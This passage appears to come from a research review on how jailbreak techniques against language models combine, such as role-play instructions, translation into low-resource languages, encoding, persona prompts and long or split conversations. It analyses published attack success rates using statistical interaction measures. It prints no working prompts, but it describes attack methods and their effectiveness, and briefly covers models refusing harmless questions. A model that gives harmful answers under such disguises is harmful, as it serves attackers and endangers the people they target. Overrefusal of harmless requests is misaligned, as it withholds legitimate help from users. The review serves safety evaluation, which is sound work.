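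*Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more elaborate disguises did not steadily increase attack success either, and sometimes did not increase it at all. But the paper also has evidence against the masking view, since Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 mini resisted prompts with one kind of disguise but often failed on prompts that combined several.

Any masking effect in the best-defended models must be very small, because single disguises rarely work on them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried each of six fixed disguises, including encodings and a role-play template, on 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of judges confirmed 80 harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 from Claude Fable 5, which is 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts. Even if two of the disguises accounted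 for all 80, their separate rates would sum to about 1%, so a combination that never worked could be subadditive by only about 1 percentage point. If a combination of these disguises produced harmful answers noticeably often, it would almost have to be superadditive.

Franco did not test such pairs, and the low rates do not mean the models are safe against other methods. Attacks that used the model's answers to find better wording succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. Some single changes still work on newer models. A one-step persuasive rewriting, which could include role-play, succeeded on 7.6% of requests with Fable 5.1, up from 0.4% with its predecessor.

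### Personas in long conversations

Masking can also happen because one shift wears off as another grows. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied this with role-play and conversation length. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and compared the results with a baseline that had no persona. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron.

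Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. In half of them the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user asked for everyday help, such as recipes and travel plans. The questions came in two orders, for a total of 36 conversations per model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue. At each point they asked the model the 450 questions in XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script.

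At the start, models with a persona refused fewer harmful questions than the baseline models without one. Their refusal rate was significantly higher at every later point, and by the later rounds it had reached or passed the baseline. This convergence means that the two shifts, the persona and the added rounds, are subadditive. For example, if a persona lowers refusals by 10 points at the start and by none after 100 rounds, the interaction contrast in non-refusals is −10 points.

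The pattern was weaker in larger models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted the models into three size classes. Each step up in size reduced the change in harmful-question refusals between the first and last rounds by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 13.6.

The obvious explanation is that the persona's effect weakens. The models kept to their characters less well as the conversations went on, and their answers came to resemble those of the baseline. Even the longest conversations fitted well within the models' context limits, so the persona instructions were still in the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because those instructions receive less attention as other text accumulates.

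Fading cannot be the whole explanation, however. Personas faded less in the interviews than in the conversations about everyday tasks, yet refusals of harmful questions rose more in the interviews. At the start, models with a persona also refused more harmless questions than the baseline did, and these refusals increased during the interviews. Part of the apparent gain in safety there may therefore have been a general reluctance to answer. In the everyday conversations, refusals of harmless questions fell, and the models became better at telling them from harmful ones.

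The scoring also affects the result. Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, so an answer that dodged a harmful question in character counted as a failure to refuse. In one example, a model playing the office manager Michael Scott answered a question about shooting a politician by talking about exposing the politician in public. As the character fades, the same model may refuse outright, which would raise the refusal rate without reducing harm.

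The content of a conversation probably matters as much as its length. The conversations here were harmless until the test question, whereas in Singhania and colleagues' study another model kept writing follow-up messages to a harmful opening prompt. Even harmless conversation does not always return a model to its default behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations with no assigned persona. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or the self-awareness of AI. A persona might therefore keep its effect after a hundred rounds on those topics, even though it lost its effect after a hundred rounds on recipes and travel plans.

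## How the choice of scale decides whether effects add up

Almost all the interaction contrasts for compounding and masking have been measured in percentage points, and some change sign on another scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The benefit of driving 10 km/h faster therefore depends on the starting speed if it is measured in minutes, but not if it is measured in kilometres per hour.

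### Three standards of "no interaction"

The interaction contrast measures the gap from the first standard, additivity in percentage points:

expected p11 = p10 + p01 − p00

The next standard uses odds, the ratio of unsafe to safe answers, and their logarithm, the log-odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 12% about −2, and a rate of 2% about −4. Under additivity in log-odds, each shift adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor:

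expected odds11 = odds10 × odds01 / odds00

Independent action treats the shifts as separate chances to fail. Of the requests that are safe at baseline, a fraction (1−p10)/(1−p00) stays safe under role-play and a fraction (1−p01)/(1−p00) stays safe in the other language. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the fractions multiply, and

expected p11 = 1 − (1−p10)(1−p01)/(1−p00)

The invented rates of 2%, 10%, 12% and 35%, which gave a contrast of +15 points, show how far the standards can diverge.

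| Standard | Expected combined rate | Observed rate of 35% is |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20.0% | 15.0 points higher |
| Independent action | 19.2% | 15.8 points higher |
| Log-odds | 42.6% | 7.6 points lower |

The same table is superadditive by two standards and subadditive by the third.

When both shifts do harm alone, independent action predicts a lower combined rate than simple addition, but the gap is negligible at low rates. *Interaction as Departure from Additivity in Case-Control Studies* traces the additive standard for rare outcomes to this idea, which toxicologists call simple independent action. However, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) point out in *Interpretation of Interaction* that effects that add in log-odds come close to multiplying the rates when rates are low. Two shifts that each triple a rate of 1% would give about 5% by simple addition and nearly 9%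 by multiplication.

### How a threshold makes effects compound

Suppose a model answers a harmful request only if its tendency to comply passes a threshold. This tendency varies between requests, and each shift raises it by the same amount for every request. If most requests start far below the threshold, the first shift takes only a few past it but brings many others close, so the second takes many more past it. If half the requests start above the threshold, the first shift takes most of the rest past it, leaving few for the second.

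When the starting distances follow a logistic distribution, the share of requests past the threshold is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the log-odds. This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. The table applies two shifts of +2 each from three starting points.

| Starting log-odds | Baseline | Either shift alone | Both shifts | Sum of the effects | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
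| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 22.0% | +28.0 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 126.2% | −28.0 points |

The shifts are identical in every row and never interact in log-odds. In percentage points, they compound strongly, add up exactly or mask each other, depending only on the model's baseline rate. Independent action gives expected rates of 21.0%, 71.6% and 97.2%, so by that standard the shifts compound in every row, though barely in the last.

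The two views may therefore disagree partly because the tested models differed in how safe they were under single shifts. Of the six models listed earlier from the long-context study by Fu and colleagues, the four with positive contrasts responded unsafely at most 16% of the time under either single shift. The two with negative contrasts did so more than 80% of the time on fragmented requests alone. A threshold would tend to produce this pattern even if the shifts combined in the same way in all six models.

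### Role-play and language in the 2023 data

The role-play and language experiment by Deng and colleagues supports a different conclusion on each scale. They used 315 requests, 300 from a collection published by Anthropic and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated the requests into nine languages, three each with a large, medium and small amount of text on the web. Both models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Google Translate translated the answers into English, and GPT-4 labelled them.

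With both shifts applied, the unsafe-response rate was 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. The table compares these rates with what each standard predicts from the other three cells.

| Standard | ChatGPT, expected | ChatGPT, interaction | GPT-4, expected | GPT-4, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 81.6% | −0.7 points | 33.3% | +7.5 points |
| Independent action | 74.7% | +6.2 points | 31.9% | +8.8 points |
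| Log-odds | 97.9% | −2.4 | 72.2% | −1.3 |

GPT-4's two shifts compound in points and against independent action, but mask each other in log-odds. ChatGPT's shifts do the same except in points, where their effects add up. Results for individual languages also depend on the scale. Of the 18 model-language pairs, 12 have a positive contrast in points, but all 18 have a negative contrast in log-odds.

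Those log-odds figures depend on very few unsafe answers. The English baselines, which all nine languages share, are 2 unsafe answers out of 315 for ChatGPT and 3 for GPT-4. One more or one fewer unsafe answer in a baseline would change a contrast in percentage points by only 0.3, but it would move ChatGPT's log-odds interaction to −2.0 or −3.1, and GPT-4's to −1.0 or −1.7. Possible labelling errors add to the uncertainty. GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of human raters in a preliminary test (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two mislabelled answers could double ChatGPT's baseline or reduce it to zero.

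Deng and colleagues also ran the plain requests through ChatGPT three more times with some randomness in its responses. The average unsafe-response rate was 0.42% in English and 11.44% in the other languages. Combining these rates with the original role-play rates gives a log-odds interaction of about −2.9.

The sign of the interaction is more certain than its size. The interaction would be zero in log-odds only if the English baseline were about 20 unsafe answers for ChatGPT and 11 for GPT-4.

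A better check leaves out English and compares the three languages with the most web text (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) to the three with the least (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The baseline then contains 41 unsafe answers for ChatGPT and 34 for GPT-4, out of 945 each.

| | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, role-play | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most web text | 4.34% | 81.90% | 3.60% | 40.21% |
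| Least web text | 14.92% | 79.37% | 10.16% | 44.76% |

In log-odds, the interaction is −1.5 for ChatGPT and −0.9 for GPT-4, both at least four standard errors from zero. In points, it is −13.1 for ChatGPT and −2.0 for GPT-4, and the GPT-4 figure is within the noise. Deng and colleagues suggest that the role-play instruction dominates the model's decision, so differences between languages have little influence. These figures fit that explanation. GPT-4's +7.5 points also seems to come mainly from switching from English to another language, with no sign of further compounding as the languages become rarer.

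### Language and conversation length by the same standards

Singhania and colleagues' results for language and conversation length depend less on the choice of scale. From turn 1 to turn 5, the unsafe-response rate rose from 21% to 36% in English and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. The expected rate for Japanese at turn 5 is 49% if the effects are added in percentage points, 46.5% under independent action and 52.2% if they are added in log-odds. The observed 62% exceeds all three, and the interaction in log-odds is +0.40.

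These rates are averages over four models, and log-odds calculated from averages can show an interaction that none of the models has. The appendix has usable Japanese figures for two of the four. The interaction is +0.35 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and +0.24 for the 70-billion-parameter one, each more than two standard errors above zero.

A conversation counts as unsafe from its first unsafe reply onwards, so independent action would mean that the same share of initially safe conversations stays safe in each language. In English, 79% of conversations were safe at turn 1 and 64% were still safe after turn 5, so 81% of those that began safely stayed safe. At that rate, 53% of all Japanese conversations would have been safe after turn 5, but only 38% were.

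The five chances to fail in each conversation could still explain part of the excess. If Japanese multiplied the accumulated risk by the same factor over five turns as it did at turn 1, the expected rate would be about 54%. (The factor is ln 0.66 / ln 0.79 = 1.76, and the expected rate is 1 − 0.64^1.76.) Repeated chances could account for only about 5 of the 13 points by which the observed rate exceeds the simple sum.

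### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. Whether an interaction is removable matters whenever a measured rate is used to study something that can't be observed directly. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this issue about memory experiments, in which psychologists measured how often people recalled an item and drew conclusions about the information in their memory. He drew four rising curves that could relate the recall rate to the amount of information. For the same four recall rates, forgetting was faster in one condition than in the other under two of the curves, equally fast under the third and slower under the fourth.

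A tester may use an unsafe-response rate to infer how strongly a model resists harmful requests, but nobody knows the curve that links resistance to the rate. Loftus showed that if we know only that such a curve always runs in one direction, the reliable conclusions come from crossover interactions, in which the order of two conditions depends on the setting of the other axis.

This rule treats compounding and masking differently. Suppose two shifts each do harm alone and do more harm together than either does alone. Call the lower single-shift rate s and the higher one m. The steps from p00 to s and from m to p11 cover separate parts of the scale, so we can always stretch the scale to make them equal, which removes the compounding. The Japanese result, for example, disappears on any scale where going from 36% to 62% counts the same as going from 21% to 34%. Exceeding several standards makes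 a claim of compounding more robust, because the scales that would remove it are less natural, but the claim still depends on the choice of scale.

Masking can be independent of scale. If the weaker shift raises the rate at baseline but adds nothing to the stronger shift, its effect shrinks to zero on any scale that increases with the rate. A reversal is an even clearer case. Adding phonetic spelling to Manjusha and Emani's persona text cut Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 31.9% to 0.4%. With neutral instructions the rate was already 0.0%, so phonetic spelling cannot have lowered it there, and no choice of scale makes the two effects additive or compounding.

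Compounding would be equally secure only if one of the shifts were harmless or protective alone and harmful in combination. Singhania and colleagues' appendix has some possible cases. In seven of the 18 pairings of a model with Spanish, French or German, the model was safer in that language than in English at turn 1 but less safe by turn 5. With Mistral Large 2, for example, the rate was 22.3% in German and 24.5% in English at turn 1, but 45.2% in German and 40.2% in English by turn 5. The turn 1 gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and none of the seven pairings has two gaps that are both clearly larger than chance would produce.

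A logistic curve gets steeper up to 50% and flatter above it. If all four cells are below 50% and the combination is subadditive in points, it must therefore be subadditive in log-odds too. If all four are above 50%, a superadditive result in points must also be superadditive in log-odds. Most of Bugnot and colleagues' single rewritings had rates far below 50%, so their evidence for masking does not depend on choosing points over log-odds.

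Crossovers are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. Berrington de González and Cox warn that counting only crossovers as interactions would miss important removable ones. They also think it is a mistake to remove an interaction by switching to a scale that nobody can interpret. For example, taking the cube root of a measurement may make the effects additive, but the cube root means little unless the measurement is a volume.

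### Floors and ceilings

A rate cannot pass 0% or 100%, so near either limit a test may be unable to show an interaction that exists. For example, ChatGPT's rate was 28.25% for plain requests in Bengali and 72.06% for role-play in English. Adding the two effects to the baseline gives 99.7%, so the 100% ceiling limited the interaction contrast to at most +0.3 points.

Floor effects are the bigger problem for well-defended models. Starting from log-odds of −8, one shift of +2 raises the rate from 0.03% to 0.25%, and two such shifts together raise it to 1.8%. The combined rate is seven times either single rate, but the contrast is only +1.3 points, which a test with a few hundred requests could easily miss.

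Log-odds are undefined when a measured rate is zero. In Fu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a contrast of +42 points, but both of its cells for outright requests were zero. Statisticians often handle zeros by adding half a case to every count. Here that gives a log-odds interaction of +2.0 with a standard error of 2.0, which is no evidence of an interaction.

On fragmented requests, the long surrounding text raised Claude's rate of unsafe answers from 16% to 58%, an increase of 2.0 in log-odds. If Claude's true rate on short outright requests were 0.1%, the same increase would take it to 0.7%, and a test of 100 requests would find no unsafe answers about half the time. The long text may therefore raise the log-odds equally for both kinds of request, with the effect on outright requests going undetected because their rate is so close to zero. Even so, the long text added 42 percentage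 points to the rate of unsafe answers on fragmented requests.

Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" when one shift seems to have no effect in one condition. If the effect there were exactly zero, the two shifts could not be additive on any rising scale. But a test has little power to detect small effects when scores are near 0% or 100%, so they advise against drawing that conclusion from a condition that was too easy or too hard.

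### Which scale suits which question

Epidemiologists have argued for decades over whether to judge joint risks on an additive or a multiplicative scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) note that researchers often test for departures from multiplication, perhaps because case-control studies have long been used or because researchers believe multiplication reflects the biology. Recent work favours the additive scale. Thompson and Zhao (2020) quote a 2007 reporting guideline that describes a consensus for using that scale in public health and clinical decisions.

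Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a Swedish study of lung cancer. Compared with non-smokers who had no asbestos exposure, the risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers without asbestos exposure, 10.2 times for non-smokers with it, and 43.1 times for people with both. Multiplying the separate effects predicts 221.3 for people with both, while adding them predicts 30.9, which was not significantly different from the observed 43.1. The data therefore fit no interaction on the additive scale but a strongly negative one on the multiplicative scale. The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale was the right one for that question, and the results on it suggested that quitting would prevent about as many cancers per thousand smokers whether or not they had been exposed to asbestos.

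Percentage points are also the right scale for expected harm from a language model, for the same reason. If 50,000 harmful requests reached GPT-4 in the combined condition, a contrast of +7.5 points would mean about 3,700 more harmful answers than expected from the single shifts. Percentage points also show where a fix would prevent the most harmful answers. Bringing GPT-4's other languages down to the English rate would prevent 5.0 harmful answers per 100 plain requests and 12.5 per 100 role-play requests, so the fix would help more with role-play even though the interaction is negative in log-odds.

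Questions about mechanism are harder, partly because the word has two meanings. VanderWeele (2012) defines a mechanistic interaction as one in which some individuals would have the outcome with both exposures but not if either were absent. Applied to a model, this means that some requests draw a harmful answer only when both shifts are present. Percentage points can establish this. Every request that fails in the combined condition either fails under one of the single shifts or needs both, so the share that needs both is at least

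p11 − p10 − p01

For GPT-4 the bound is 40.71 − 28.25 − 5.96 = 6.5%, or about 184 of the 2,835 request–language pairs. This count assumes that GPT-4's labels are correct and ignores any remaining randomness in the answers. For ChatGPT the bound is −1.3%, which is uninformative.

The other meaning concerns how the shifts act inside the model, which a count of this kind cannot show. In the threshold example that starts from −4, 38% of requests fail only with both shifts, although each shift gives the same push whether or not the other is present. To test what happens inside the model, a tester should choose the standard that the proposed mechanism implies. This is additivity in log-odds for a single threshold, at least if the logistic curve is roughly right, and independent action for separate routes to failure.

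If safeguards are redundant, so that a harmful answer has to get past two independent checks, and each shift weakens a different check, the rates multiply and the expected p11 is p10 × p01 / p00. This formula gives more than 1,100% for ChatGPT and 177% for GPT-4. Rates above 100% are impossible, so this simple version of redundancy cannot explain how role-play and language combined in these models, unless the true English baselines were several times higher than the measured ones. For English and Japanese conversations, the formula gives 58%, which is closer to the observed 62% than the prediction from any of the three main standards.

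The choice of scale can reverse which of two models appears more prone to compounding. In Singhania and colleagues' data on Japanese and conversation length, the interaction contrast is +7.4 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and +16.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. In log-odds, it is +1.27 for the smaller model and +0.35 for the larger. The combined rate was 94.2% for the smaller model and 65.4% for the larger, and near a ceiling a few points represent a large change in the odds. Log-odds suit this comparison better because they depend less on how close each model is to a limit, but they do not show which model is safer to use. Even if the smaller Llama's log-odds interaction were zero, it would still be the worse choice because its combined rate is higher.

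Log-odds also have no finite value for a cell with no unsafe answers, and the comparisons that matter most for current models may include several such cells. If evaluators publish the number of requests and unsafe answers in each cell, readers can apply whichever standard fits their question and see how much the result depends on two or three answers.

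## Whether the model still understands the combined prompt

No choice of scale can correct an unsafe-response rate that mixes refusal with confusion. A model usually has to understand a harmful request before it can give a harmful answer, so as a rough approximation

unsafe-response rate = share of requests understood × share of understood requests answered harmfully

Two shifts can weaken refusals and at the same time make a prompt much harder to read, as in this invented case.

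| Condition | Understood | Answered harmfully, if understood | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Role-play | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Encoding | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Role-play and encoding | 20% | 80% | 16% |

Among the requests that the model understood, the interaction contrast is +12 points, although the contrast of −32 points in the last column looks like strong masking. A more capable model that understood every prompt and had the same tendency to answer would give harmful answers to 80% of the combined prompts.

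Extra turns give a model more chances to fail, which can make a combination look worse than it is. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer at every turn in English and a 10% chance at every turn in another language. If replies are independent and one harmful reply makes the whole conversation unsafe, then after five turns 22.6% of English conversations and 41.0% of those in the other language are unsafe. The contrast is 41.0 − 22.6 − 10 + 5 = +13.4 points, even though the effect of the other language is the same at every turn.

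### Translating the role-play instruction as well

In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues kept the role-play instruction in English and put the harmful request in another language. When they used Google Translate to put the instruction into the same language as the request, ChatGPT's average unsafe-response rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%. The rate fell most in low-resource languages, which have little text on the web, and least in high-resource languages.

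The interaction contrast for ChatGPT was −0.7 points with the English instruction and 58.66 − 72.06 − 10.19 + 0.63 = −23.0 points with the translated one. A tester using the same model and requests can therefore find either additive effects or strong masking, depending on how much of the prompt they translate.

The translated version also produces a crossover. Switching to another language raises the rate of harmful answers on plain requests from 0.63% to 10.19%, but lowers it under role-play from 72.06% to 58.66%. No change of scale can remove this interaction, but it may have nothing to do with refusals. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT only partly understood the translated instruction, which accidentally prevented harmful answers.

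The order of the languages supports this explanation, but there are others. The instruction was popular because it worked in English, and a translation may be less persuasive even to a model that understands it. Google Translate may also have garbled it. Machine translation did not damage the plain requests this way, as their unsafe-response rate was 11.15% when a machine translated them and 10.19% when people did, but the role-play instruction may be harder to translate. Giving ChatGPT harmless questions under the translated instruction would have shown whether it could still follow the role-play.

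### Conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and kept only those that stayed unusually close to the original when translated into the target language and back. This left 47 single requests and 55 multi-turn conversations.

Translating single requests had little effect. Only DeepSeek-V3 had harmful-response rates above 10% on these requests, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Rates were much higher in multi-turn conversations, at 52.7–83.6% across the seven models in English, 41.8–70.9% in Kiswahili and 21.8–58.2% in both isiXhosa and isiZulu. But these conversations came from a collection of successful human attacks, so they had already worked on some model in English. The large gap between single requests and conversations may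 be due as much to that selection as to the number of turns.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast their single-turn results with a rate of 83.49% for Kiswahili (Swahili), which they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT. That figure cannot be for translation alone. On plain requests, ChatGPT averaged 14.92% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and its rate for Bengali was 28.25%, so its rate for Swahili was at most about 16.5%. The 83.49% figure would fit the role-play condition. Translation into Swahili was therefore already a fairly weak attack in 2023.

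The lower multi-turn rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu came with more irrelevant and nonsensical answers, which suggests poor comprehension rather than better safeguards. To test this, Marx and Dunaiski asked native speakers to correct the opening message and then continue the conversation themselves. The last column is calculated from the two published averages.

| Language | Automated translation | Human testers | Change in points | Relative change |
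|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.3 | +21% |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.0 | +29% |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +1.0 | +2% |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.3 | +27% |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.7 | +26% |

The increases for isiXhosa and isiZulu are probably about 12 to 13 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 12.3 and 12.7, which agree with the table. Its conclusion gives 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, which match neither the changes in points nor the relative changes.

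Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But the English rate also rose by 15.3 points with nothing to translate, which is a problem for this conclusion. Human testers could change their approach after each reply, which alone may explain the gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Individual skill also mattered a lot, with rates from 29.17% to 78.79% among the three isiZulu testers. The set of models probably changed too, since the automated averages fit counts over all seven models (45.71% is 176 of 385 conversations), while the human testers used only three.

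Poor translation may still explain much of the original gap between languages. The four languages rank in the same order on jailbreak success as on translation quality. But they also rank in nearly the same order by amount of web text, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap comes from bad translation or from the model's poor understanding of the language.

### Translating one part of a request

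Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split harmful requests into the words that ask for something and the words that name the harmful content. For example, the harmless request "write a short guide to pruning apple trees" would split into "write a short guide" and "pruning apple trees". They put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions of each request, and left any remaining words in English. Of 300 sampled requests, 190 passed the checks in all nine versions. Each of four models answered each version once.

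The main comparison changes only which part of the request is translated, keeping the request, the target language and the number of translated parts the same. In most cases, models refused more often when the asking words were translated than when the harmful content was. The difference in refusal rate was 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 5.3 points in Spanish and −0.5 in Chinese for DeepSeek. It was below 2 points in both languages for GPT-5.4-mini, and 13.7 points in Spanish and 2.6 in Chinese for Mistral Small 4. Only Mistral's Spanish result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

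These results also contain complete two-by-two tables, although both changes belong to the language axis. The table gives the unsafe-response rates for Spanish, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Neither part | Asking words only | Harmful content only | Both parts | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 0.0 points |
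| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% | −1.5 |

There is no sign of compounding. For Gemini and Mistral, translating the harmful content accounts for nearly all of the increase. For DeepSeek, the effects of the two Spanish changes overlap, and Zhou and colleagues found the overlap significant for refusals but not for harmful answers. The harmful content is also longer than the asking words (14.3 characters against 6.1 in the Chinese versions), so the amount of translated text could explain some of the difference between the two parts.

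Zhou and colleagues tested whether Gemini's result came from misunderstanding the prompts by asking it, in a separate task, to state each prompt's request and topic. Gemini identified both correctly for 70.4% of prompts. Among requests where it did so in both versions being compared, refusal rates differed by 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the 5.3 points in the full sample. Misunderstanding the prompts therefore does not explain Gemini's result.

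Analyzing only the prompts a model understands has a weakness. Translation affects which prompts those are, so the remaining requests may be simpler or more blatant than those that drop out. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues based their main result on the full sample. The same caution would apply to the invented contrast of +12 points among understood requests.

### Encoded requests over several turns

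Encoding and conversation length are hard to study together because encoding often confuses models. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) came close to the necessary comparison in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now old, the same encoded requests both in a single message and split across several. They labelled 382 cases by hand for whether the answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the question.

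| | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | not measured | not measured |
| Encoded request | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| Encoded request, when understood | 28.7% | 36.1% |

Two of the four cells are missing because Gibbs and colleagues dropped unencoded requests, which had almost never succeeded in early tests. The contrast is 3.1 points minus whatever the extra turns add to the success rate of unencoded requests. If both unencoded rates were near zero, the contrast would be about +3 points, which could well be chance with this number of cases.

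The gap between one turn and several grows from 3.1 to 7.4 points when only the requests the model understood are counted. Misunderstanding may therefore have hidden some of the effect of splitting a request across turns, although the model may have understood different requests in the two formats. The averages also combine models with opposite patterns. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful requests worked only in one turn and none only over several, but it often failed to understand requests in either format.

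Splitting a message also lengthens the conversation only slightly, because it adds turns but not hours of earlier discussion. The more recent *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful aims and one attempt each, but an attack-generating model wrote the single-turn versions separately, so the wording differs as well as the number of turns. None of the studies discussed here tests all four combinations of plain or encoded requests and short or long conversations. The long-context study by Fu and colleagues comes closest, but it used fragmented requests rather than encoded ones.

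### Separating confusion from refusal

The simplest control for comprehension is to add a third label for invalid answers, alongside harmful and harmless. In Marx and Dunaiski's single-turn test, language had a clear effect on the mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated answers (p < 0.001). When they merged the harmless and unrelated answers, language had no significant effect on harmful answers (p = 0.089). Language therefore seems to have mainly affected how often the answers made sense.

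Blank and unfinished answers should be handled separately from other answers. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Gemini returned 18 blank answers, ten of them in the nine main versions. Counting those ten as failures to refuse would have inflated the two main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points. In a trial with a limit of 1,024 tokens, one model hit the limit on 10.0% of answers, and this share varied by 6.8 points between versions. Raising the limit to 4,096 reduced the share of unfinished answers to 0.8% for Gemini.

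Labeling responses as invalid does not catch fluent answers to the wrong question. Matched harmless requests help because they show whether the model can still do ordinary tasks under the same shift. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages on three small open models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. A model that understood nothing would refuse both kinds at about the same rate, so the 34-point gap in low-resource languages shows that these models could still tell many of them apart.

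The models' internal activity also suggests that they often recognize a request as harmful but fail to refuse it. Aziz and colleagues used high-resource languages to find a direction in that activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In most of the other languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was often true even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall in these languages, so fewer reached the range associated with refusal. Artificially raising the scores restored many refusals, but not all.

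Aziz and colleagues scored only refusals, so some of the other answers may have been useless. They also tested one shift at a time. To check that a model still understands a prompt with combined shifts, a tester would need harmless requests in all four cells.

### The same facts in one turn and in several

Long and short conversations can be compared fairly only if both contain the same information. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *DailySafe*, using 195 everyday conversations with images, each three or four turns long. The users have ordinary goals, but something earlier in the conversation, such as a chopping board that has touched raw chicken, makes the next step dangerous. The test therefore measures whether models notice a hazard, not whether they refuse a harmful request.

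In one condition, the researchers combined all the user's messages and images into a single request, in the original order. Across 16 current models, the average safety rate fell from 57.4% to 56.2%. It rose for seven models and fell for nine, with changes ranging from −10.8 points for MiMo-V2.6-Flash to +6.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Merging the turns did not make the models safer on average, even though the original conversations gave them more chances to fail, since one unsafe reply failed the whole case. An effect of conversation length in one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another, even with the same facts.

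Merging the messages also removes the model's earlier replies, and those replies can steer a conversation. A second test in *DailySafe* kept the turns separate and changed one earlier fact. In one pair, the user asks about entering a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance in a vehicle either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. The two versions in each pair had the same final question, images and earlier replies, and in half of the 60 pairs those replies were neutral acknowledgements. The four models tested told the user to go ahead 64 to 72 percentage points more often when the hazard was absent. Their caution therefore depended largely on the earlier fact. The same design would suit long conversations that end in a harmful request, with a harmless request of similar form as the control.

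### Equal numbers of attempts

Deng and colleagues' multilingual data show how much unequal numbers of attempts can distort an interaction. They also counted an attack as successful if a request drew a harmful answer in at least one of the nine other languages. Under that count, the success rate for plain requests rose from 10.19% to 44.76% for ChatGPT and from 5.96% to 27.30% for GPT-4. With the role-play instruction, the rates were 99.37% and 79.05%.

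This is a reasonable way to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, but English gets only one attempt. If these figures replace the averages in the two-by-two tables, ChatGPT's contrast moves from −0.7 to −16.8 points and GPT-4's from +7.5 to +24.5. The answers are the same, but this counting rule produces much stronger masking in ChatGPT and much stronger compounding in GPT-4.

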